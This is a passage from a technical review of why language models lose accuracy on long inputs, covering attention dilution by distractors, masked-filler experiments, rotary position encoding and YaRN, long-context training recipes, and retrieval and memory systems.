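This conclusion fits poorly with their own explanation. At the measured gaps, random passages add very little to the sum of exponentials, so removing them should barely change the evidence's share of attention. Random passages probably compete more strongly than the repeated filler used for those measurements, but they would have to compete nearly as strongly as look-alikes to explain equal gains. Length seems to do some harm that competition for attention doesn't explain, and in other experiments, accuracy drops even when a mask hides the distractors from the model.

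### A bound on accuracy

The formula gives all off-topic text the same score, but real scores vary. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that a longer input is more likely to contain a distractor that scores high by coincidence. For example, one of the turns about the boiler might mention where the plumber had lunch. Ghaffari and colleagues based a theorem on this possibility.

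They assume that the evidence's score never exceeds a cap γ, and that the scores of the N distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They also assume that if the model puts less than a share ρ of its attention on the evidence, its accuracy is at most a0, which could be the accuracy of guessing.

If ρ is one half, a single distractor with a score above γ is enough to push the evidence below the required share, however low the other distractors score. For other values of ρ, the critical score is γ + τ·ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), where τ is the softmax temperature. Let t be the critical score divided by σ. One distractor stays below it with probability Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and all N do so with probability Φ(t)^N. In the remaining cases accuracy is at most a0, so overall

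accuracy ≤ a0 + (1 − a0)·Φ(t)^N.

With t = 4, only about one distractor in 32,000 scores high enough to do damage. If a0 is 0.125, as in a guess among eight answers, the bound is 0.97 for 1,000 distractors, 0.76 for 10,000 and 0.16 for 100,000. Giving the evidence a slightly larger advantage, by raising t from 4 to 5, brings the bound for 100,000 distractors back to 0.98. In general, the cap has to grow roughly like σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand distractors and 5.3 for a million.

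This growth is slower than the ln N in the rule for a single relevant token, but the two results are compatible because the theorem counts only failures caused by a single distractor. Ghaffari and colleagues mention that many low scores can also add up to cause a failure, but they leave this out of the bound, even though it can matter far more. With σ and τ set to 1, ρ to one half, t = 4 and 1,000 distractors, the exponential of the evidence's score is at most 54.6, while those of the distractors add up to about 1,650, so the evidence receives around 3% of the attention. Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy would then be no better than a0, or 0.125, but the bound is 0.97. The bound is an upper limit on accuracy and shouldn't be used as a forecast. It comes closer to the true accuracy when scores vary widely, because the highest score then dominates the sum.

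### Tests with decoys

Ghaffari and colleagues first tested the prediction on GPT-4o. They hid one fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences from a novel, together with several decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was a decoy's value, so the model had confused candidates rather than inventing an answer. The evidence for a decline is weak, though, because if the six errors had fallen at random among the 40 trials, none would have fallen in the 100-sentence trials about 15% of the time. The best fit of the theorem's curve also puts a0 at 0.78, which is far too high to be the accuracy of guessing among several values.

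Another of their experiments kept the length at about 20,000 tokens and changed only the kind of distractor. Each input had 300 short records, one of which answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated or gave other kinds of facts about the same fictional world. When every record had the form "X's castle is Y" for a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. When the other characters also shared the surname Baratheon, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 98%.

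It seems odd that a shared surname would make the task easier. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still identified the right record, but it also did so without the shared surname. The error counts are small enough that chance may have played a part. Claude's 89% reflects four errors in 36 answers, after about a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 made two errors in one condition and one in the other. When it erred, it cited the correct record but gave the wrong answer, so it had found the evidence and failed to use it.

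Their most detailed test used the secret code again and varied how many of fifty distractor sentences matched the evidence in everything except the number. The rest were generic filler. They ran 15 trials per condition on the small model Gemma-3-4B. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of picking at random among the evidence and the matching sentences.

| Matching sentences among the 50 | Gemma-3-4B | Random choice |
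|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The curve has the same steep start and flat end as the results in *The First Drop of Ink*, but it is close to what guessing would produce. Softmax gives the same numbers as guessing if the matching sentences all receive equal scores and the filler receives almost no attention. The result is therefore consistent with competition for attention, but a perfect reader would have done no better. The Wikipedia passages are stronger evidence because only one of them contained the answer.

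### How well the assumptions hold

Ghaffari and colleagues checked whether scores are independent and normally distributed by measuring how much attention each distractor sentence received in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They used 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences and analysed the logarithm of each sentence's attention as a stand-in for the raw scores. In both models, extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. With 100 sentences, the measurements weren't independent either, partly because attention depended on a sentence's position regardless of its content.

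They still consider the theorem a useful guide, because the highest standardised value in Llama averaged 93% to 97% of √(2 ln N). That agreement is partly a coincidence, since the expression holds for very large N and is too high for small samples. The highest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5, whereas the figure for Llama was 2.96. For Gemma with 50 sentences, it was 4.18, compared with about 2.2 for normal draws. Unusually high-scoring distractors therefore seem to be more common than the theorem assumes, which would make the problem worse, although dependence between the scores could make it either better or worse.

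Treating attention as a single step is a greater simplification, because models have dozens of layers and each layer's output shapes the next layer's queries. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval in a full model. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of passages and name the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 passages at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000. The largest collections contained between 950,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the question set. On web search queries, the model named the right passage 95.8% of the time with 500 passages and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

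In one important layer, the right passage's share of attention in the six heads that did the searching fell from 0.82 to 0.002, which reduced its odds by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew twentyfold, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a fall in the right passage's score relative to the others. The model encoded each passage separately, so the passage's key couldn't depend on how many others there were. The change must have come from the query, which earlier layers had built partly from the text they attended to. Dilution in early layers apparently gave later layers a query that matched the right passage less well, and a theorem about a single attention step doesn't cover this effect.

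Gollapudi and colleagues built the full collection from about 24 look-alike passages for each query and filled the smaller collections by drawing from it at random. With 500 passages, only about one query in four had any of its own look-alikes present. Larger collections therefore had stronger distractors as well as more of them. The small model was also processing inputs far longer than those it was trained on. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without any training on the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections, so the decline isn't limited to small models.

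Having several layers can also help, since the model has more than one chance to find the evidence. With 5,000 passages, at least one head in that layer ranked the right passage first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%. For some queries, then, a head had picked out the right passage but the other heads outweighed it.

Reasoning before answering gives a model still more attempts to find the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove that the attention a reasoning token gives to the evidence limits how much of the evidence it can carry. In their experiments, reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Their proof still allows for a reasoning token to form a better query. For example, if a user who has said they are vegan asks for restaurants in Lisbon, a model that first writes "does this user have any dietary restrictions?" is much more likely to find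 "vegan" than one that lists restaurants immediately.

The cap on the evidence's score is an assumption about how the model is trained and designed. Gollapudi and colleagues retrained their model with every score multiplied by the logarithm of the number of passages and a learned constant, so that the gaps between scores widen as the collection grows. On HotpotQA with 10,000 passages, this raised the proportion of correct choices from 0.5% to 56.8%. Letting the later layers read only the 256 passages that had scored highest in a middle layer raised it to 78.5%. That gain supports the diagnosis, because the step mainly removes competitors. Sharpening helped a model trained with it, but did harm when Gao and colleagues applied it to an already trained model. The repair was also incomplete, since on the web search queries the right passage still received only 2% of the attention in the largest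 collection.

Bansal and colleagues raise the score differently, by briefly training the part of the model that produces queries on the input the model is about to answer from. This improved Qwen3-4B by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-input benchmarks. The score therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed cap, although ordinary training may do little to widen the gap between relevant text and distractors as inputs grow.

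Ghaffari and colleagues define N as the effective number of distractors, meaning those with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. They don't count every distractor because that would predict a drop in accuracy as filler accumulates, yet Gemma-3-4B still found the code every time among 400 generic sentences, or about 5,400 tokens. Even distractors that resemble the evidence don't always lower accuracy much. When the passage with the answer came first, Gemma's accuracy on 40 real questions was 55% with either 10 or 30 retrieved passages. Moving that passage further back among 20 passages lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 20 percentage points.

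The effective number, N, makes the theorem more realistic but harder to test. It depends on the question and the model's scores, so it can't be determined from the dialogue alone. Several hundred turns about a boiler may add almost nothing to N when the question is about dinner, but a great deal when the user asks what the plumber said in March. Inferring N from the accuracy curve can make the theorem fit almost any result. A proper test would measure the scores first and use them to predict accuracy, which the experiments with Gemma and Llama don't do.

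## Harm from length alone, and what long-context training changes

Adding text to an input makes it longer as well as more distracting, and most experiments change both at once. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They took short problems that models can often solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The result resembles a dialogue in which a user explains a problem early on and asks about it much later. The problems were of four kinds:

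- VarSum lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. The problem and some worked steps came before the filler, and the specific question came after it.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, with the four options after the filler.
- HumanEval asks for a short program, with the description before the filler and the instruction after it.

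The evidence was always a single block at the start of the input, where models find it most easily. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the two open models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97.0% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On VarSum, Mistral-7B still recited 99% of the lists, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%. Retrieval was not perfect everywhere, since Mistral's recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the same length.

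Exact recitation also proves less than the paper's title suggests. In the recitation test, the model is told which sections to copy and can look up the text a few words at a time. On MMLU, it has to output only the number of the correct option, so it must find and use the evidence before it writes anything. It could pass the recitation test and still retrieve too little before answering an MMLU question.

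### Whitespace and masked tokens

To reduce the distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace. In another version, they masked the filler, blocking all attention to it but numbering the later tokens as if it were still there. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler. In the "whitespace first" column, the whitespace came before the evidence, and the question came right after the evidence. The starting accuracies are from the essay runs, and those in the other runs were within seven points.

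| Model and task | No filler | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace first | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
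| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so competition for attention cannot explain the losses in the last column. On MMLU, Llama lost nearly as much with masked filler as with essays. On VarSum, it lost 35 points more with essays than with masked filler, so the content of the essays probably did harm of its own. Losses were larger with masking than with visible whitespace in five of the eight rows, which is odd because masking should remove any distraction the whitespace caused.

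In one example of this failure, the model was asked to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, it restated all of this correctly, including that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine the answer.

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using whitespace as filler. The models' losses were mostly smaller and less regular. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and none on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU and scored 14.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so Claude probably often failed to name any option. The Claude figures call for some caution because the paper's text and table name different versions of the model, and the rows for VarSum and HumanEval are identical, presumably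 because of a copying error.

### Reciting the evidence and starting again

When a model can recite the evidence in a long input but not use it, one remedy is to separate the two steps. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant text, then gave it only that text and the question in a new, short prompt, so the model in effect did its own retrieval. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

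Most of that gain seems to come from the shorter input. Without filler, the method raised accuracy only from 70.6% to 76.2%. Between no filler and 26,250 tokens, accuracy fell by 9.5 points with the method and by 35.1 points without it.

The results for GPT-4o are less clear. On two sets of questions from RULER, a collection of long-input tasks built largely around needle tests, recitation raised its scores by at most 4.0 points. The gains were 1.8 and 2.0 points on inputs of 4,000 tokens, and 0.0 and 2.2 on inputs of 128,000. If length were the main obstacle, recitation should have helped most on the longest inputs, although it is probably also harder there. Du and colleagues gave no RULER results for the open models because recitation failures made them less accurate than when they answered directly.

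### Distances that training rarely covers

The masked inputs differed from the short ones only in how far the question was from the evidence. Distance affects attention through the model's position encoding. Most open models use rotary position encoding, which *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail. This encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n then depends only on their content and the distance m − n.

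The pairs rotate at different speeds. Pair d turns by b^(−2d/D) radians per token, where D is the number of values in the query and b is traditionally 10,000. If D is 128, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, argue that models handle long distances between tokens badly because training contains few examples of them. A sequence of L tokens has L − i pairs at distance i, so in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 only once. Short documents make the imbalance worse. In a widely used training corpus cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total.

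An and colleagues tested the idea by training two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of up to 4,096. During training, they measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance between tokens had occurred roughly 100 billion times in their training. How often a distance occurred in training therefore predicted success better than the maximum training length did.

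They also devised STRING, a fix that needs no additional training. It replaces the largest distances between tokens with smaller ones that were more common in training, and leaves nearby distances unchanged. In a model with a 128,000-token window, a token 120,000 positions back would be treated as if it were about 77,000 back. STRING raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens from 66.6 to 81.7, and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6.

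Many of the gains were in finding text. Llama 3.1 70B's average on InfiniteBench, a set of nine long-input tasks, rose from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70% of that increase came from looking up values by their keys, where the score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. Its score for answering questions about English texts rose only from 13.7 to 16.7. But the score for following chains of variable assignments in RULER, which takes more than search, also rose, from 59.2 to 95.6.

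Du and colleagues think the same imbalance in training contributes to the losses they measured with masked tokens, but neither group tried STRING on Du's tasks. The imbalance also doesn't explain some of the results well. Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.3 points on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens. Distances of that size cannot be rare in the training of a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, and An and colleagues found that the model's ability to find hidden numbers dropped markedly only beyond 90,000 tokens.

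The "whitespace first" results are another difficulty, because the model lost accuracy even though the question came directly after the evidence. The whitespace was visible to the model, so it could take attention or disturb the model in some other way. If Du and colleagues had placed filler before the whole input and masked it, rotary encoding would have kept the distances between the remaining tokens the same, and the output should have matched that for the short input. In a model with rotary encoding, extra length can do harm only by changing those distances or by adding tokens that the model can attend to.

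### A control for masking

Liu first repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. So the loss isn't limited to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. But masking also leaves a long stretch of positions with no tokens, which doesn't occur in ordinary training. To test whether this matters, Liu compared masked filler with the same filler left visible.

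In the secret-code task, however, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 48% and 54%, although the same filler had barely reduced accuracy when visible. If masking isolated the effect of length, the visible filler should have done at least as much harm. Liu concludes that masking measures the effect of the unfamiliar gap. Visible filler may also help in a way that masked filler cannot, because its tokens can attend to the evidence and pass information to later tokens.

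Liu's results on MMLU at about 4,000 tokens suggest the same thing. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with visible whitespace. Whitespace evidently reduces accuracy, at least for this model, perhaps because thousands of spaces in a row are so unlike ordinary text. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, so we don't know how much it would reduce accuracy at 30,000 tokens.

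*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studied prompts that contain many separate items to process. Padding each item with sentences such as "The sky is blue" increased its average length from about 136 to 326 tokens but barely changed the success rate. However, a line in capitals marked the padding as irrelevant, which made it easy to ignore.

The gap may account for much of the loss, so the masked results are only weak evidence that extra tokens alone reduce accuracy.

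### Shorter reasoning after unrelated text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models that reason before answering by putting a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem. The model needed nothing from the passage, since the complete problem came at the end of the input. The results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
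|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and lost some accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues examined two of the models by problem difficulty and found that the loss was mostly on medium and hard problems. The size of the loss can also vary widely between models. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6%.

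The reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, included a brief note that the Shakespeare passage was irrelevant, then continued with no sign of confusion. The model reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, but then spent much less time checking it.

To test whether the added text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model generate 64 tokens in their place. They kept the remaining reasoning the same and varied only the text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when given the problem alone, 26% when 128 tokens of unrelated text came first, and 46% when 16,000 did. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a check, became rarer.

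Unrelated text can thus lower accuracy even when the model has no trouble finding the problem. The difference in filler may explain the apparent conflict with *Lost in the Noise*, where models reasoned more as distractors became more similar to the question. Unlike Shakespeare, text similar to the question gives a model more material that seems worth considering.

### Stretching the position encoding

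Long-context training is further training that lets a model use longer inputs. It usually includes a change to the position encoding, because in longer inputs the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in the original training. In a model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair from the earlier example turns through only 27 degrees. At 65,536 tokens it would turn through more than a full circle.

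The simplest solution is to divide every angle by 16, so that all positions fall within the old range. But then the fastest pair turns by less than 4 degrees from one token to the next, instead of 57, and the model has trouble telling neighbouring tokens apart.

YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, adjusts each pair according to how fast it rotates. If a pair turns more than 32 times within the original window, YaRN leaves its angles unchanged. If it completes less than one turn, YaRN divides its angles by the full factor of 16. For pairs in between, YaRN blends the two treatments.

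YaRN also sharpens attention by multiplying all attention scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)², where s is the length of the new window divided by that of the old one. When s is 16, the factor is about 1.63. Sharpening lowered accuracy when Gao and colleagues tried it within a model's normal range, but Peng and colleagues chose YaRN's factor for models they had extended beyond that range.

The model then needs some training with the new angles. Peng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 for 400 steps on books cut into pieces of about 64,000 tokens. This took about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount used in the original training. Another 200 steps on pieces of the same length extended the window to 128,000 tokens.

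### The recipe for Qwen2.5-1M

Developers can also lengthen the training inputs in stages. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba did this for models that accept a million tokens.

The initial training used inputs of 4,096 tokens and then 32,768. Three further stages used inputs of up to 65,536, 131,072 and 262,144 tokens. In each of these stages, three quarters of the inputs had the maximum length and the rest were shorter, to preserve the model's ability with short texts. During training, the developers raised b in the rotary encoding from 10,000 to 10 million. Raising b greatly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly but barely affects the fast ones. With D at 128, the slowest pair would take about 49 million tokens to complete a turn.

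Training on long documents alone was not enough, because the next word in a book or a program usually depends on nearby text. The developers therefore added exercises that require the model to use distant text, such as filling in a missing passage, finding a paragraph by keyword or position, and putting shuffled paragraphs back in order.

The models then learned to follow instructions, first from inputs of up to 32,768 tokens and then from a mixture of short and long ones. For the long inputs, a model wrote questions about passages in long documents, and a software agent answered them by using retrieval and reading the documents piece by piece. The long-context models therefore learned partly from the output of a retrieval system. A final round of training on human preferences used only samples of up to 8,192 tokens, but still improved the ratings of answers to long inputs.

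None of these inputs was longer than 262,144 tokens. To reach a million, the developers ran the model with Dual Chunk Attention, which divides the input into chunks and reuses small distances between them so that no distance exceeds the trained range. They combined it with YaRN's sharpening.

Yang and colleagues measured the 14-billion-parameter model on RULER after each stage of the initial training.

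| Longest training input | Score at 4K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 96.8 | 92.2 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| 65,536 tokens | 96.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 56.0 |
| 131,072 tokens | 96.5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| 262,144 tokens | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 87.6 |

The last stage improved the score at 128,000 tokens by 3.8 points, even though the previous stage had already covered that length. This fits An and colleagues' argument that models need many examples of a given distance between tokens, because longer inputs contain more pairs of tokens that far apart.

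### What the training repairs

Long-context training improves a model's ability to accept long inputs and search them. A 14-billion-parameter model with this training found a hidden number in every test with up to a million tokens of irrelevant text. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it scored 92.2, compared with 53.0 for the ordinary version. Adjusting only the distances between tokens and the sharpness of attention, without further training, raised the ordinary version's score to 78.1.

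The gain is smaller when an answer depends on many pieces of evidence. LV-Eval tests such questions with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. At that length, the ordinary model scored 0.8 without the adjustments and 39.4 with them, while the long-context model scored 43.3. At 16,000 tokens, well within the ordinary model's trained range, the two models scored 53.0 and 54.5. The training prevented a collapse on very long inputs but barely improved how well the model combined evidence.

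A larger model did better with less long-context training. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on inputs of only up to 32,000 tokens, but with the adjustments it beat the 14-billion-parameter long-context model at every length on LV-Eval. Its scores were 60.4 against 54.5 at 16,000 tokens and 45.2 against 43.3 at 256,000.

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit in other models of the time. It hid simple facts, such as "Mary travelled to the office", in long books and asked questions such as "Where is Mary?" Most models answered questions about one fact well only up to about 4,000 tokens, while the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Qwen2.5 model, did so up to 64,000. No model without task-specific training reached 85% accuracy on questions that needed two facts once those facts were inside a book. A version of Mistral extended with YaRN, Peng's method, did poorly on longer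 inputs, although YaRN had given stable results in predicting the next word of long texts.

### Small models trained on the task itself

BABILong also contains a counterexample to the idea that small models fail on long inputs while retrieval stays reliable. Kuratov and colleagues trained several models of 130 to 137 million parameters on the benchmark's own tasks. Two, built on GPT-2, read text in 512-token segments and carried a small set of numbers from each segment to the next as memory. Their training inputs were at most 16,000 tokens long. One still did well at more than 11 million tokens, and the other answered questions about a single fact in texts of up to 50 million tokens.

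Retrieval did much worse. When GPT-4 received the sentences most similar to the question, it answered about 60% of single-fact questions correctly, whatever the length of the text. For questions that needed two or three facts, retrieval accuracy fell below chance. To answer "Where is the milk?", for example, a system may need both "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". The sentence about the hallway does not mention milk, so a search based on similarity can miss it. Retrieval also lost the order of the sentences, which matters when Mary moves several times. Kuratov and colleagues say they did not optimise the search, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

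The small models' task was easier than it appears. The hidden facts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can quickly learn which words distinguish these facts from the surrounding book text. In an analysis of one model, the memory changed mainly when the model read one of these facts, so it had in effect learned to filter for one type of sentence. Users state their preferences and plans in far more varied wording, so the same training would probably work less well on real dialogue.

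The two GPT-2 models also avoid the usual problems of a long input because each step of attention covers only a short segment and the memory, so they never have to handle thousands of distractors at once or attend across long distances. But Kuratov and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on 1,000 single-fact examples, and the accuracy of both became nearly uniform across lengths within their windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Ordinary models can therefore learn to ignore a lot of text if they are trained on examples of what to look for.

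### Training against distractors

More recent work tries to teach this skill in a general form. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large base model, gives evidence that ordinary long-context training does not teach it. Adding artificial long-context data improved the model's scores on standard long-input benchmarks. But when the developers put documents that didn't contain the answer before factual questions, accuracy fell 30% to 40% relative to its level without documents. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced this relative drop to 10%. The model had to answer from its own knowledge, so the test measures how well it ignores irrelevant text rather than how well it finds evidence in a long input.

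The training method matters a lot. *Lost in the Noise* tried several methods on the small model Qwen3-4B, using training examples with the same kinds of distractors as its tests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer, and another also rewarded the model for identifying the helpful part of the input. The table gives average scores over 11 tests.

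| Training | With random chat added | With misleading text added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and for using helpful text | 40.8 | 33.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, which the researchers attribute to its forgetting earlier skills. Rewarding the use of helpful text added only about two points to the gain from rewarding correct answers. (The paper reports a much larger gain with random documents, to 55.5, but the 11 scores it lists average about 44.7 when calculated as in its other rows.) Some of the improvement may reflect better general problem-solving. Rewarding only the answer raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems with random chat added from 16.5 to 25.8.

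Supervised training can work on a narrower task. In the controlled arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues (a different group from the Qwen developers), training with strong distractors also helped on unfamiliar kinds of problems. On PrefEval, fine-tuning also helped on topics the model had not seen in training.

The choice of distractors may matter for long inputs. *LongTraceRL* (2026) takes them from the records of an AI agent searching for the answer, so the model trains on text that a real search would return. It reports consistent gains over earlier reinforcement-learning methods on five long-input benchmarks, with models from three families. All its training questions came from Wikipedia, but the gains carried over to financial, legal and programming documents.

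*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains a model to do roughly what Du and colleagues did with a prompt. The model marks the evidence and then briefly summarises it for the question, and training rewards both steps as well as the final answer. Unlike in Du's method, the model learns to organise several pieces of evidence before reasoning about them, which could help with the questions on which long-context models still lose the most accuracy.

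## How retrieval and memory systems keep the input short, and where they fail

A retrieval system selects the evidence outside the model, so most of the dialogue never enters the model's input. Without retrieval, even a model trained to mark the evidence before it answers has to process the whole dialogue first.

### Searching the dialogue

In the simplest RAG pipeline, software splits the dialogue into passages, such as single turns or a request and its reply. An embedding model, separate from the model that answers, converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user asks for a restaurant in Lisbon, the embedding model converts that request too, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between the request's vector and every stored passage vector. It then gives the k most similar passages to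 the answering model along with the request. Some systems rank passages by shared words instead, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight.

The answering model's input is therefore about k times the length of a passage, plus the question, however long the dialogue grows.

A passage that ranks below the top k search results never enters the model's input, so it can't compete for attention or affect the answer. If the user asks for a restaurant, a thousand more turns about the boiler will usually leave the input unchanged, because they are too unlike the request to rank in the top k. Off-topic text is therefore the easiest kind to exclude, and look-alike text is the hardest to exclude because the search selects passages that resemble the question.

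A search can still miss the evidence in a long dialogue, because more turns will outrank it by chance. Suppose each other turn has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking above the sentence about being vegan. If there are 1,000 other turns, about one will outrank the sentence, and a search with k = 5 will almost always find it. The same search will usually miss it among 10,000 other turns, because about ten will rank higher.

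Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, using 483 questions and a collection that grew from 64,000 to 326 million tokens. Up to 512,000 tokens, the added documents came from other subject areas. Beyond that, they came from a pool of 160,280 documents that included many near misses, such as a person's income for the wrong year. The table shows how often the top ten results contained the needed documents. The embedding model is Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which found more of the needed documents than any other embedding model tested.

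| Measure | 64K tokens | 512K | 30M | 326M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, average share of needed documents found | 93.0% | 92.8% | 83.1% | 68.2% |
| Embeddings, all found (questions needing several) | 80.0% | 78.8% | 58.5% | 30.4% |
| Embeddings with reranking, all found | 77.0% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| BM25, all found | 35.8% | 26.6% | 11.6% | 3.0% |

Making the collection eight times larger with documents on other subjects barely affected the embedding search. The steep losses came in collections far larger than one person's chat history. The 326 million tokens would fill about three thousand of the longest PrefEval dialogues. Reranking, in which a second model compares each candidate with the question more closely, helped only in the larger collections. The exact percentages depend on the questions, which Lin and colleagues chose partly because they were difficult for this same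 embedding model.

### Writing a memory first

A memory system adds a writing stage before the search. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into summarising, storing and retrieving. After a conversation about cooking, a language model might write the summary "user is vegan". The system then compares this summary with its existing entries and adds, changes or deletes entries accordingly. If the user later mentions having started to eat fish, the system can replace the old entry. When the user asks for a restaurant, the system searches its entries much as a RAG system searches turns.

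Mem0, a widely tested memory system, follows these steps closely. A-MEM writes longer descriptive notes and links them together. StructMem stores people, things and their relations as a graph and returns the part of the graph around whatever the question mentions.

Plain RAG leaves the answering model to handle outdated statements. A store of raw turns keeps both "I'm vegan" and the later "I've started eating fish", and the search may return only the older one. A memory system can address this by updating entries, but it has to select what to store before the user asks the question. It may leave out a passing remark about a restaurant's noisy back room, which becomes relevant when the user asks where to take a grandfather who is hard of hearing.

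### What a missed fact costs

The cost of a missed fact can be estimated with a simple formula. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds all the needed evidence, Aₛ the accuracy on those questions with the short input, and a0 the accuracy when evidence is missing. Then

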